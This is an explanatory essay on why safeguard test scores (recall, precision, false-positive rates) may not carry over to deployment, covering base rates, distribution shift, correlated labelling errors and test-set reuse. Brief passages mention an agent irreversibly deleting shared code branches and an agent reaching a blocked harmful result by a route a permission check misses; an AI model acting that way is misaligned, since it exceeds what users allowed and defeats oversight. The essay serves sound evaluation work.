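# Why test-set scores may not predict how deployed AI safeguards behave, and why it matters who labels the test cases

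## What a test-set score says about a safeguard

A safeguard is a component around an AI system that stops or flags harmful inputs, outputs or actions. Companies add safeguards because training alone does not make a model refuse every harmful request. The builder of a safeguard (the person, team or company that designed it) usually measures it on a test corpus, a fixed set of recorded cases that someone has already labelled with the right answers. The result is a percentage, such as 90 per cent of harmful requests caught. This score describes performance on the recorded cases, but most people want to know how the safeguard will behave in use. That can be quite different, depending on which cases went into the corpus, who labelled them and what surrounds the safeguard when it runs. Builders often collect and label the cases themselves, so their assumptions can affect the test as well as the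 safeguard.

Content filters are the most familiar kind of safeguard. When a user asks a chatbot how to make a toxic gas from cleaning products, for example, a small model reads the question before the chatbot does, and the user gets a refusal. A monitor watches an AI agent, which is a model that carries out a task by itself with software tools. If a shop lets an agent handle refunds, a monitor can read the agent's log and alert an employee when the agent opens the payment records of a customer who never wrote in. A permission check decides whether an action may happen. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a case that the check in its programming agent, Claude Code, should block. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning side copies of a program's code, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The user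 may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and the deletion was irreversible.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes safeguards of this kind as widely used and often effective, but imperfect against deliberate attacks. It also says that the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI is a key challenge for policymakers.

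### The standard test

To test a safeguard, a builder first collects cases. Each case is the input the safeguard would have when making a decision: one message for a content filter, a stretch of the action log for a monitor, or a command and the conversation behind it for a permission check. Cases can come from past traffic, staff, a model that generates them, or a public collection. The set should include both harmful and benign cases. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to automated testing, warns that one-sided tests produce one-sided tuning. For example, a filter scored only on harmful requests can get a perfect score by blocking everything.

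Each case then needs a reference label, the answer counted as correct, which is usually "harmful" or "benign". People assign the labels, or another model does so from written rules. Many cases are easy to label, but a question about the lethal dose of a common painkiller is harder, because it could come from a nurse or from someone in danger, and the message alone may not show which. Anthropic suggests that a good test task is one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If a test's builder drops every case that fails this standard, the labels will be more reliable, but the test will probably be easier.

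The builder runs the safeguard on every case and compares its decision with the label. Many safeguards produce a number, and the builder sets the threshold above which it counts as a flag. Safeguards that use language models may decide the same case differently between runs, so a careful tester runs each case several times.

Suppose the corpus holds 1,000 cases. Every one of them lands in one of four cells (the numbers are invented):

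| | Labelled harmful | Labelled benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard flags it | 180 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) | 220 |
| Safeguard lets it pass | 20 (false negatives) | 760 (true negatives) | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of these counts:

- Recall is the share of harmful cases that the safeguard catches: 180 of 200, or 90 per cent.
- The false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it lets through: 20 of 200, or 10 per cent. It always equals one minus recall.
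- The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that it wrongly flags: 40 of 800, or 5 per cent.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful: 180 of 220, or about 82 per cent.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that match the label, is 94 per cent here, but it is a poor guide because a filter that never flagged anything would get 80 per cent on the same corpus. Precision also needs care because it depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. The base rate is one in five in this corpus but usually far lower in live traffic, and precision drops with it. All four measures are meant to describe cases that are truly harmful or truly benign, but the table only records how somebody labelled them.

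If the builder lowers the threshold, the safeguard catches more harm but also blocks more innocent requests, so a recall figure is of little use without the false-positive rate. Where to set the threshold depends on priorities. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, gives the example of a hiring tool, where missing a good candidate may be the worse mistake and recall matters most, and of a content moderation tool, where precision may matter more. The counts also treat all misses as equal. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) object to this kind of averaging in *RADE*, a proposal for judging deployed language-model systems by cost and risk. They point out that a badly rewritten sentence and an unauthorised account action each count as one error, though the first wastes a minute of a user's time and the second may cost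 a customer money.

A measured recall of 90 per cent comes from one sample of 200 harmful cases, and another sample would have given a slightly different figure. Testers describe this uncertainty with a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range computed by a method that would capture the true recall in about 95 of 100 such samples. The interval runs from about 85 to 93 per cent for a safeguard that catches 180 of 200 cases, and from about 70 to 97 per cent for one that catches 18 of 20, although both have a measured recall of 90 per cent.

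*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty interval for the wider population is larger because it also accounts for which questions happened to be included in the benchmark. Even that interval doesn't account for wrong labels or for live traffic that comes from a different population. In either case, more test cases will produce a narrow interval around the wrong number. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends calling such results "observed frequency" or "empirical rate" rather than "probability", because the test measured resistance to specific prompts.

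### One component or the running system

Replaying recorded cases to an isolated safeguard is a component test, while an end-to-end test measures the whole running system, from the first input to the final consequence.

If the shop adds a permission check on its refund agent's payments, the check can be tested in two ways. In a component test, the builder feeds the check several hundred recorded refund requests and counts how many of the improper ones it refuses. In an end-to-end test, the testers put the agent into a working copy of the shop's system, write to it as honest and dishonest customers, and then see which refunds went out. Anthropic makes a related distinction between the transcript of a run and its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

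*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, sorts evidence in a similar way. Tests of permission checks and monitors are component evidence, the ordered record of prompts, tool calls and approvals is trajectory evidence, and the consequences for users, records and money are outcome evidence. Srivastava also distinguishes failures from harms. A permission check may approve an improper refund that the bank then rejects, and a monitor may correctly raise an alert when nobody is reading alerts. A component test records a miss in the first case and a success in the second. It also doesn't measure coverage, the share of harmful events that reach the safeguard at all, because the test sends every case to the safeguard.

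End-to-end tests take more work to set up than component tests. Singapore AISI asks evaluators to access the system as its users do and to reproduce its tools, filters and stored memory of earlier sessions in an environment sealed off from live services. It still considers component tests useful when a system does badly. If private data has leaked, for example, it helps to know whether that happened during a tool call or in the final reply, because the two leaks need different fixes.

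### When a score carries over to use

A test has external validity if its results generalise to real-world conditions. This definition comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The guide mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes safeguard testing, but the definition applies equally well to safeguards. The external validity of a safeguard test depends on four conditions.

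The test cases have to resemble live traffic. Suppose that of the 200 harmful cases in the table, 160 are blunt requests and 40 are veiled ones. The filter catches 156 of the blunt requests and 24 of the veiled ones, a recall of 90 per cent. If veiled requests make up 60 per cent of harmful traffic after launch, recall falls to 75 per cent, even though the filter hasn't changed. This difference between test cases and live traffic is called a distribution shift. To guard against it, Singapore AISI wants test sets to include implicit and explicit queries, malicious and benign ones, and different kinds of user.

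The labels have to be right, or at least their errors have to be independent of the safeguard's. Random labelling mistakes make a score less precise and tend to lower it, because a correct decision counts as an error when the label is wrong. If the label and the safeguard make the same mistake on a case, which is called a correlated error, the test counts the safeguard's decision as correct and cannot reveal the mistake.

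A test result applies only to the version of the safeguard that was tested, with its particular threshold and instructions, and to the version of the model it was placed around. Yu and colleagues recommend recording all of this in detail, including access dates and the exact wording of prompts, since even a small change of prompt may alter safety judgements considerably. Srivastava would give each piece of evidence an expiry date and withdraw it when a part it depends on changes. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends reporting on safeguards for each major deployment configuration, because a company may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms and access tiers. Abbas and colleagues add that a system close to the limit of its computing resources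 may respond to heavy load by switching off a verifier or shortening the text it takes into account. The safeguard would then be missing at the busiest hours, and no recorded test would show this.

Finally, the recording has to capture how people, models and the safeguard react to one another, which recordings do poorly. When the check in Claude Code refuses a command, it tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. A corpus of commands from sessions that ran without the check doesn't include the agent's second attempt. If that attempt is harmless, a wrongly blocked command has led only to a retry, and the false-positive rate makes the check look worse than it is. The attempt might also reach the same harmful result by a route that the check misses, and then recall makes the check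 look better than it is. People also adapt, for example by rewording a question after a refusal. Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which users who have to confirm commands by hand stop paying close attention to what they approve. Similarly, an employee who has dismissed fifty false alarms from a monitor may well dismiss the next alarm too.

Readers cannot tell from the table whether any of these conditions holds, because a well-matched corpus and a badly matched one can produce the same four counts.

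### Why builders test on recordings all the same

Testing a permission check on recorded commands is safer than testing it on a working database, because a recorded command to erase the database never runs, even if the check fails to stop it. Harmful cases are also rare in most ordinary traffic, and a corpus lets the builder test a safeguard on 200 of them in an afternoon instead of waiting months for them to turn up.

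Anthropic lists further advantages of automated tests: they speed up development, anyone can reproduce them exactly, they do not affect users, and a team can run them on every code change. One alternative, monitoring live use, shows how people really behave, but problems reach users before the builder learns of them, and the data has no labels. Another, the A/B test, gives different users different versions, but it takes days or weeks and needs enough traffic to show a difference.

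Recorded tests are most useful for comparing two versions of a filter. Both versions face the same cases, so much of the chance variation from the selection of cases cancels out. If the old filter catches 180 of the 200 harmful cases and the new one catches 186, the difference might consist of eight new catches and two new misses, and the builder can read those ten cases. Many faults in the corpus also affect both versions alike, so they distort the difference between the scores less than the scores themselves. This stops being true once the builder tunes the filter to the corpus, because the tuned version gains an advantage on these cases that it will not have elsewhere.

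Even a small test set can be useful for comparing versions of a system. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to a system tend to have large effects. A set of that size is much weaker evidence of a safeguard's recall in use, since the interval for 20 harmful cases runs from 70 to 97 per cent.

Anthropic notes that automated tests can create false confidence when they do not match real usage. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation can also draw testers towards whatever a machine can score easily. For a content filter, that would mean single messages with an obvious label. An attack spread over twenty harmless-looking messages is harder to record, label and score, so testers may leave it out.

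## How cases get into the test set

Most test sets mix cases from several sources. Each source over-represents some kinds of case and leaves out others, which changes the score even when every label is right.

### Where the cases come from

Public benchmarks are free and let outsiders compare different companies' filters. They tend to contain blunt requests and attacks that were already well known when the benchmarks were compiled. They contain little that is specific to one product, such as improper refunds at a particular shop. Builders can also train on them, on purpose or by accident.

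The builder's own staff can write test cases that cover a product's particular risks before anyone has used it. But they can only write cases they think of, so a team that overlooked veiled requests in Portuguese when designing a filter will probably overlook them when testing it too.

A language model can produce far more cases than a team can write. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, extracted more than 1,000 safety rules from over 150 official policy documents in areas such as finance, law and education. They then had models with weak safety training write examples that break each rule, and generated a harmless counterpart on the same topic for each example. The benchmark has more than 100,000 cases and covers enough areas to show large differences in performance between them. LlamaGuard 4, a filter from Meta, had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, here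 out of 100) of 83.5 on cybersecurity and 5.3 on rules from the EU's AI Act. The low score may only mean that Meta never designed the filter to enforce those rules. Generated cases over-represent harms that written rules already cover, and the even split between harmful and harmless cases is very different from real traffic.

Incident logs contain real events, but only the ones that somebody noticed. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes six test sets drawn from the live traffic of the security company Sangfor. They contain harmful cases that Sangfor's filter had missed and benign cases that it had wrongly flagged, and staff wrote more benign cases where there were too few. Any filter would do badly on a collection of its own mistakes, however well it handled everything else, so an improved version will look much better by comparison. Sangfor also tested on three sets of published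 attacks to check that the gains extended beyond its own traffic.

A random sample of live traffic reflects how often each kind of case occurs in use, but it contains few harmful cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a team would have to label about two million randomly drawn messages to find 200 such cases. Teams can save labour by labelling only what the existing filter flags, but the test set then leaves out any harm the filter misses, a problem called verification bias. Live traffic also comes only from current users, and a product that hasn't launched has none.

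### Why rare harms produce mostly false alarms

Precision falls as the base rate of harm falls, and the drop is large when harm is very rare. Suppose a filter has a recall of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The table shows its results on a million cases when half are harmful and when one in 10,000 is.

| Per million cases | Half are harmful | One in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
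| Harmful cases | 500,000 | 100 |
| True alarms | 475,000 | 95 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 99% | 0.9% |

The filter is equally good in both columns. It still flags 95 per cent of harmful cases and 1 per cent of benign ones, but in the right-hand column there are so many benign cases that 1 per cent of them swamps the true alarms. In general, if *r* is recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the base rate, then

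precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

OpenAI compares this with testing for rare diseases. If one person in 10,000 is ill, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates that signs of psychosis or mania also appear in one message in 10,000, and signs of suicidal thinking in 0.05 per cent of messages. At a base rate of 0.05 per cent, the filter in the table would have a precision of about 4.5 per cent.

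A false-positive rate of 1 per cent may be acceptable if each of the 10,094 alarms only sends a message to a slower, more careful model, but probably not if each one blocks a user or takes up five minutes of an employee's time. To make half of the alarms true, the builder would have to cut the rate to just under 0.01 per cent.

A small corpus can't show whether the builder has succeeded. Even if a filter raises no false alarms on 800 benign cases, its actual false-positive rate could be about 0.4 per cent, or nearly 4,000 false alarms per million benign cases.

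### Easy cases and hard cases

Recall and the false-positive rate both depend on how difficult the cases are, so if live cases differ in difficulty from test cases, knowing the live base rate is not enough to correct the precision with the formula above. Medical researchers call this effect spectrum bias. A diagnostic test looks better when it only has to separate very ill patients from healthy volunteers than when it has to classify people with mild or ambiguous symptoms. Spectrum bias is a form of selection bias, which arises whenever the way cases enter a sample is related to the results they give.

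*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested how the difficulty of benign prompts affects AI filters' scores. For each filter, it subtracted the share of benign prompts blocked from the share of harmful prompts blocked. For one text filter, the difference was 87 percentage points with ordinary benign prompts but only 22 with deliberately difficult ones, so its false-positive rate was 65 points higher on the difficult prompts. Another filter was much steadier, with differences of 80 and 71 points. A builder who tests on recipes and holiday plans will get a lower false-positive rate than one who tests on questions about medication.

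Harmful cases vary in difficulty too. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available filters on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 that Young wrote for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3 per cent, but it scored 91.0 per cent on the public prompts and only 33.8 per cent on the new ones. Young reports that all ten filters were less accurate on the new prompts. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2 to 49.7 per cent, though it also started from a lower score.

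Some of these drops come from the mix of cases. The public set included 500 ordinary conversations, which most filters correctly let through, while 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful, so a filter that rarely flags anything will score much higher on the public set. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1 to 24.8 per cent, but Young's totals imply that its detection rate changed little, from about 22 per cent of the harmful public prompts to between 19 and 27 per cent of the harmful new ones. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard's detection rate did fall sharply, from about 90 per cent of the harmful public prompts to roughly a third of the new ones.

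The cause of the drop is harder to establish. Alibaba may have trained Qwen3Guard on the public prompts, or the filter may have adapted to their style. The new prompts may also be harder, since their harmful aim is less explicit. Young says the study cannot prove contamination (the presence of test cases in the training data) and that researchers who write their own test prompts may favour styles they expect to succeed. The margin of error on the new prompts is 8.2 points, far too small to explain a 57-point drop. Still, 33.8 per cent is no better an estimate of performance in live use than 91.0 per cent, because nobody knows what share of real harmful requests resemble Young's prompts.

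### A self-harm filter on real logs

*Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) compares a filter's test score with its performance on real chatbot logs. Zhang and Ren built the filter at IBM to detect text about self-harm. They trained it on Reddit posts, treating posts from a forum about suicide as harmful and posts from a forum for teenagers as benign. They set aside a tenth of the 40,000 posts for testing, then ran the filter on 20,000 entries from IBM's internal logs of conversations with language models.

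| | Reddit test posts | Internal logs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.15% | 99.35% |
| Recall | 96.03% | 35.96% |
| False-positive rate | 1.77% | 0.37% |
| Precision | 98.13% | 30.19% |

Zhang and Ren write that filters of this kind become almost unusable in the real world because they refuse so many innocent requests. Their figures suggest a slightly different problem, because the false-positive rate was lower on the logs than on Reddit, while recall was worse. The percentages imply that only 89 of the 20,000 entries were harmful, and that the filter flagged 106 entries, 32 of them correctly, and missed the other 57 harmful ones. The rarity of self-harm in the logs is enough to explain the fall in precision, which would have been about 20 per cent even if recall and the false-positive rate had stayed the same as on Reddit. Accuracy rose despite the missed cases because almost everything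 in the logs was benign.

Five people labelled the logs independently, and Zhang and Ren kept only the entries on which all five agreed, so the cases the filter missed were not especially ambiguous. Its recall on borderline cases could well be even lower.

Zhang and Ren suspected that machine-written text differs from what people write, and that people use chatbots for far more topics than two forums cover. To test the first idea, in one experiment they had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. Recall fell from 96 to 70 per cent, while the false-positive rate hardly changed. They then checked whether the paraphrases kept the meaning, and more than 98 per cent of the pairs scored above 0.8 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. This check is rather weak, because one of their published examples scored 0.91 even though the paraphrase dropped most of the original post. Some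 paraphrases may therefore have lost the sentence that made a post alarming.

To broaden the filter's range of topics, the researchers ran it on the logs, had people pick out the false alarms, and retrained it with these as a third, "neutral" class. The retrained filter had a recall of 93 per cent and a precision of 82 per cent on the logs. A two-class version, in which the false alarms replaced the teenagers' posts, had a recall of 96 per cent and a precision of 75 per cent. The new training examples came from the same pool of logs as the test, so part of the gain may come from fitting the filter to IBM's own users. The researchers also ran both new filters on two public benchmarks, where accuracy looked high but precision and recall were low. They attributed this to wrong labels and to how few self-harm cases the benchmarks contain.

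### Filters that recognise the source

A filter could do well on the Reddit test only by telling the two forums apart. It could treat slang about school as a sign that a post is benign, whether or not the author was in danger. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, measured how far scores fall when a filter is tested on data from a source it wasn't trained on.

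Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47 per cent of them malicious. The filters were simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. In the usual test, called cross-validation, the tester shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been tested. Prompts from every dataset therefore appear in both training and testing. Fomin instead left one dataset out of training, tested only on that dataset, and repeated this for each of the 18.

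The study compares the two methods by AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. AUC equals the probability that the filter gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 when each dataset was new to the filter, a difference of 8.4 points. Across four underlying models, the difference ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Some of this difference may be an artefact of pooling scores from many separately trained filters, whose scales need not match.

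The average combines very different results across datasets. Accuracy fell from 94.5 to 69.1 per cent on one dataset, but only from 97.9 to 96.7 per cent on another. Results also depended on the underlying model. Filters built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9 per cent of one unfamiliar set of attacks on agents, while filters built on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of it. The usual test did not reveal this difference, because both models had AUCs above 0.99.

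Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so recognising one of these datasets is enough to label its prompts. A classifier that Fomin trained to name a prompt's dataset was right 96.6 per cent of the time. These shortcuts may not cause the whole gap, though. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, AUC changed by only 0.1 points, and large gaps also appeared on datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts. The 0.912 figure is also not a forecast for live use. Fomin notes that leaving out a dataset can make performance look worse or better than it would be in practice, depending on how the datasets relate to real traffic.

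### Templates, duplicates and lost origins

Sometimes a builder's own corpus contains similar shortcuts, and nobody notices until someone reads the individual records. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) read individual records from the corpus used to test a safeguard they had built themselves. Their audit corrects earlier versions of a paper they first released in April 2026. The safeguard looks for prompt injection, which is text that slips unwanted instructions to a model, in systems that use a standard called the Model Context Protocol to connect models to outside tools. It combines fixed rules, a comparison with stored example texts and an optional review by a language model. The test corpus had 5,000 records, 3,479 of them malicious.

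About two thirds of the records were made by placing a fixed introduction, or wrapper, in front of another text. Four of the five wrappers appeared only on malicious texts, and the fifth only on benign ones. A rule that checked only the wrapper would have caught 73 per cent of all malicious records with no false positives. The authors' engine of 93 search patterns, which searched the full text, caught 61 per cent with a false-positive rate of 6 per cent.

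The corpus also contained most of the original texts, so Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could compare the safeguard's decisions on the same text with and without a wrapper. The safeguard flagged 21.2 per cent of benign texts without a wrapper and 3.2 per cent with one. It flagged 86.0 per cent of malicious texts without a wrapper and 98.0 per cent with one. The wrappers therefore improved both recall and the false-positive rate. On the whole corpus, recall was 94.8 per cent and the false-positive rate was 11.7 per cent, but on the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, recall was 85.8 per cent and the false-positive rate was 21.1 per cent.

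These figures count a referral to a human reviewer as a flag. Without the language-model review, the safeguard referred 68.5 per cent of all records to a person and refused only 51 records. If only refusals count as flags, its false-positive rate drops to 1.5 per cent and its recall to 0.8 per cent.

Duplicates affected the averages less. More than a quarter of the records were surplus copies, but removing them changed each measure by less than one point. Duplicates do make a corpus look larger than it is. The 5,000 records formed at most 1,286 independent groups of related texts, and allowing for this widened the 95 per cent interval for the false-positive rate from 10.2–13.4 to 9.6–13.9 per cent.

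Copies are a bigger problem when the safeguard has stored one of them. Nearly three quarters of the examples it stored for comparison also appeared word for word in the test corpus. Among malicious texts without wrappers, it caught 92 per cent of those it had stored and 83 per cent of the rest. In 13 groups of identical texts, the safeguard made different decisions on different copies, which happened to help the researchers discover that it behaved differently during roughly the first 50 requests after starting up.

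Much of this had gone unnoticed because the corpus was poorly documented. Nobody had kept the script that added the wrappers, and the records didn't show which text each variant came from. Several dozen records carried the names of well-known security catalogues, although the authors had written the texts themselves from the catalogues' category headings. The list of sources therefore made the collection look more varied than it was. The audit covers one system and one corpus, so it can't show how common such faults are. But Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also reviewed six other published defences against the same kind of attack and found that papers rarely report duplicates, the share of derived records or overlap with the safeguard's own reference material.

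### How reuse wears out a test set

Even a carefully assembled test set becomes less informative as the builder keeps using it. Each time the builder changes a threshold or a rule, reruns the test and keeps whichever version scored best, some of the improvement is luck on these particular cases and does not carry over to new ones.

Suppose a builder tests 20 variants of a filter, each with a true recall of 90 per cent, on a corpus with 200 harmful cases. If the variants make unrelated mistakes, the best score will typically be about 94 per cent. With only 20 harmful cases, the chance that at least one variant gets a perfect score is over 90 per cent. Real variants of one filter make many of the same mistakes, so the effect of 20 attempts is usually smaller, but a team may make hundreds of attempts over a year. The confidence interval around the best score doesn't account for the number of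 attempts.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş acknowledge this problem in their own work and describe their results as optimistic by an amount they can't determine. Their notes give conflicting accounts of how they chose the safeguard's thresholds, but in every account the data came from the same 5,000 records they later used to test the safeguard. The usual precaution is a held-out set, which the builder never sees and so cannot tune to.

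A test set can also stop being informative because it has become too easy. OpenAI wrote in its safety documentation for GPT-5 that recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard set of requests for disallowed content, so the set no longer gave a useful signal of progress. Near-perfect scores may reflect real improvement, years of tuning to familiar cases, or both, and the scores alone don't show which. OpenAI replaced the set with harder conversations based on live use. By the time of GPT-5.5, it was building these tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well.

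### The case for difficult test sets

Builders can fairly object that such a test is meant to expose failures, not to resemble ordinary traffic. Testing a filter on 1,000 difficult cases will reveal its weaknesses much sooner than testing it on a million greetings and homework questions, and a set with many failures makes it easier to tell whether the next version is better. OpenAI still tests this way. In September 2026, it reported results for GPT-6 Astra on challenging requests that came from live use and from people trying to make the model misbehave.

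The objection is right about stress testing, but a stress test doesn't estimate error rates in live traffic. OpenAI warns that error rates on its difficult sets do not represent average traffic. Builders may enrich a test set by adding more harmful cases. If these are a random sample of real harmful traffic, enrichment changes only the base rate, and the formula for precision can correct for it. Builders may also choose cases because they are hard. This changes recall and the false-positive rate, and no formula can correct for that unless the builder also knows how common each kind of hard case is in live traffic.

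Even the size of an improvement on a test set may not carry over to deployment. OpenAI's 2025 figures on sensitive conversations allow a rough comparison, although they concern ChatGPT's own answers and not a separate filter. On a test set of difficult conversations about severe mental health symptoms, the share of answers that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27 to 92 per cent, so the share that fell short dropped by 89 per cent. OpenAI estimated a reduction of 65 per cent in live traffic. For emotional reliance on the chatbot, the reduction was 94 per cent on the difficult set and about 80 per cent in live traffic. For suicide and self-harm, the reductions were similar, at 61 per cent on the difficult set and 65 per cent in live traffic.

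## How labels are made, and how the builder's mistakes enter them

A well-chosen set of cases still gives a wrong score if the reference labels are wrong. The size of the error depends on which labels are wrong as much as on how many. When the safeguard and the labels share the same errors (correlated errors), the score rises because those errors are counted as correct answers. Correlated errors are likely when the safeguard's builder also decides what counts as harmful in the test.

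### From policy to final answer

A label starts as a policy. Suppose the shop with the refund agent has a policy against improper refunds, and the builder wants to test the permission check on payments. "Improper" is too vague for labelling, so somebody on the team writes a guideline in good faith that calls a refund improper if the order number doesn't exist or the amount exceeds the purchase price. These criteria are sensible, but they are also the two things the check looks up. If a thief uses a stranger's genuine order number to request a refund to a different card, the request can meet neither criterion. The check then approves the refund, a labeller following the guideline marks it benign, and the test counts the approval as correct.

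*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, treats this as a question of construct validity, meaning whether the label names what the system is supposed to detect. Experts who mark dark areas on an X-ray produce good labels for testing whether a program finds dark areas. Testing whether it finds the disease itself requires labels based on evidence from outside the image. Similarly, the shop's labels would support a claim that the check finds false order numbers and excessive amounts, but not a claim that it stops refund fraud.

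Next, a labeller reads each case and makes a first judgement. If the screen already shows the safeguard's decision, an unsure labeller has a reason to go along with it. Some builders then let a language model revise the labels. *Protect* (2025), which describes a set of filters for businesses, used a "teacher" model that changed about 21 per cent of the original labels, mostly by clearing items wrongly marked as failures. This may well have improved the data. But the builders also trained their filters on the teacher's written explanations, and a filter trained this way will learn some of the teacher's errors. Test labels from the same teacher would contain the same errors, so the test would not reveal them.

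Some cases remain unclear, and the builder may drop them. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), several language models voted on each case, and the researchers excluded cases without a majority and cases labelled unsafe that the models did not recognise as unsafe. This is a reasonable precaution for training data, but in a test corpus it would remove the harmful cases that are hardest for language models to recognise, and a filter built on a language model probably misses many of those. If a safeguard catches 80 of 100 harmful cases, and the builder drops ten unclear ones, eight of which the safeguard had missed, its measured recall rises from 80 to 87 per cent.

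When builders review disputed labels, they naturally look first at cases where the safeguard and the label disagree. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a filter from the company Astroware AI, reviews the filter's remaining failures on public benchmarks and attributes most of the apparent misses to wrong benchmark labels. That could be right, since most of the bad labels that the teacher model found in *Protect* were also too strict. But a review of failures leaves out the cases where the filter agreed with the label, and those labels may be just as doubtful. Suppose a filter catches 80 of 100 cases labelled harmful, a recall of 80 per cent, and a quarter of the labels are wrong among both the caught and the missed cases. If the builder corrects only the misses, recall rises to 80 out of 95, or 84 per cent. If the builder corrects all the labels, recall is 60 out of 75, which is still 80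 per cent.

Even a careful labelling procedure can miss mistakes that the annotator and the models share. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, labelled 11,100 chatbot answers to harmful requests. One person scored each answer from 1 to 10, and two more people reviewed it if that score and those from two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek, differed by more than two points. The reviewers did not see the models' scores. But if the first person and both models scored a harmful answer as safe, no reviewer read it. GPT-4o later agreed with the final labels more than any other automated judge tested. It may be the best judge of the group, but these labels are a weak check on any mistakes it shares with the first annotator.

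Correct labels are no help with harms that the builder never thought of, because nobody writes those cases and no labeller sees them.

### Same number of errors, different scores

Suppose a test set has 100 truly harmful cases and the safeguard catches 80 of them, so its true recall is 80 per cent. The labellers wrongly mark 15 of the 100 as benign. If their errors are random, about 12 of the 15 will be cases the safeguard caught and three will be cases it missed. If instead they misjudge the same kinds of cases as the safeguard, all 15 may be among the 20 it missed.

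| | Correct labels | 15 random label errors | 15 label errors on cases the safeguard missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | 100 | 85 | 85 |
| Caught, among those labelled harmful | 80 | 68 | 80 |
| Measured recall | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Harmful cases counted as false alarms | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Harmful cases counted as correctly passed | 0 | 3 | 15 |

The labellers make 15 mistakes in each of the last two columns. Random mistakes don't change measured recall, because they remove caught and missed cases in proportion, but they do raise the measured false-positive rate. If the corpus also has 900 benign cases and the safeguard flags 18 of them, its true false-positive rate is 2 per cent. The 12 harmful cases that the safeguard caught but the labellers marked benign also count as false alarms, which raises the measured rate to 3.3 per cent. With correlated mistakes, the measured rate stays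 at 2 per cent and measured recall is 14 points too high.

Reviewing the cases where the safeguard and the label disagree would catch most of the random errors, since 12 of the 15 show up as false alarms. It would miss all the correlated errors, because the safeguard and the label agree on those cases. Somebody with a different idea of harm has to look for those errors among the cases that the safeguard passed and the labellers called benign.

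Label errors can also make a safeguard's score too low. A safeguard that decodes disguised commands may catch attacks that a human labeller cannot read. If all 15 label errors were on cases that the safeguard had caught, measured recall would be 65 out of 85, or 76 per cent, which is lower than its true recall.

Medical researchers have long dealt with this problem, because many diseases have no perfect test. Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give a hypothetical example. They assume that blood culture, the usual reference test for typhoid, finds half of all infections and never gives a false positive. If a new test detects 80 per cent of infections and its misses are unrelated to the culture's, it would also appear to detect 80 per cent when judged against the culture. If the two tests' results among infected patients had a correlation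 of 0.4, the same test would appear to detect 96 per cent.

### A formula for independent errors

So far the labellers have only missed harm. They may also mark benign cases as harmful, and then measured recall changes even if their errors have nothing to do with the safeguard's. As before, let *r* be the safeguard's true recall, *f* its false-positive rate and *b* the base rate. Let *s* be the share of truly harmful cases that the labellers mark as harmful, and *e* the share of truly benign cases that they mark as harmful. Then

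measured recall = (*bsr* + (1 − *b*)*ef*) / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*e*).

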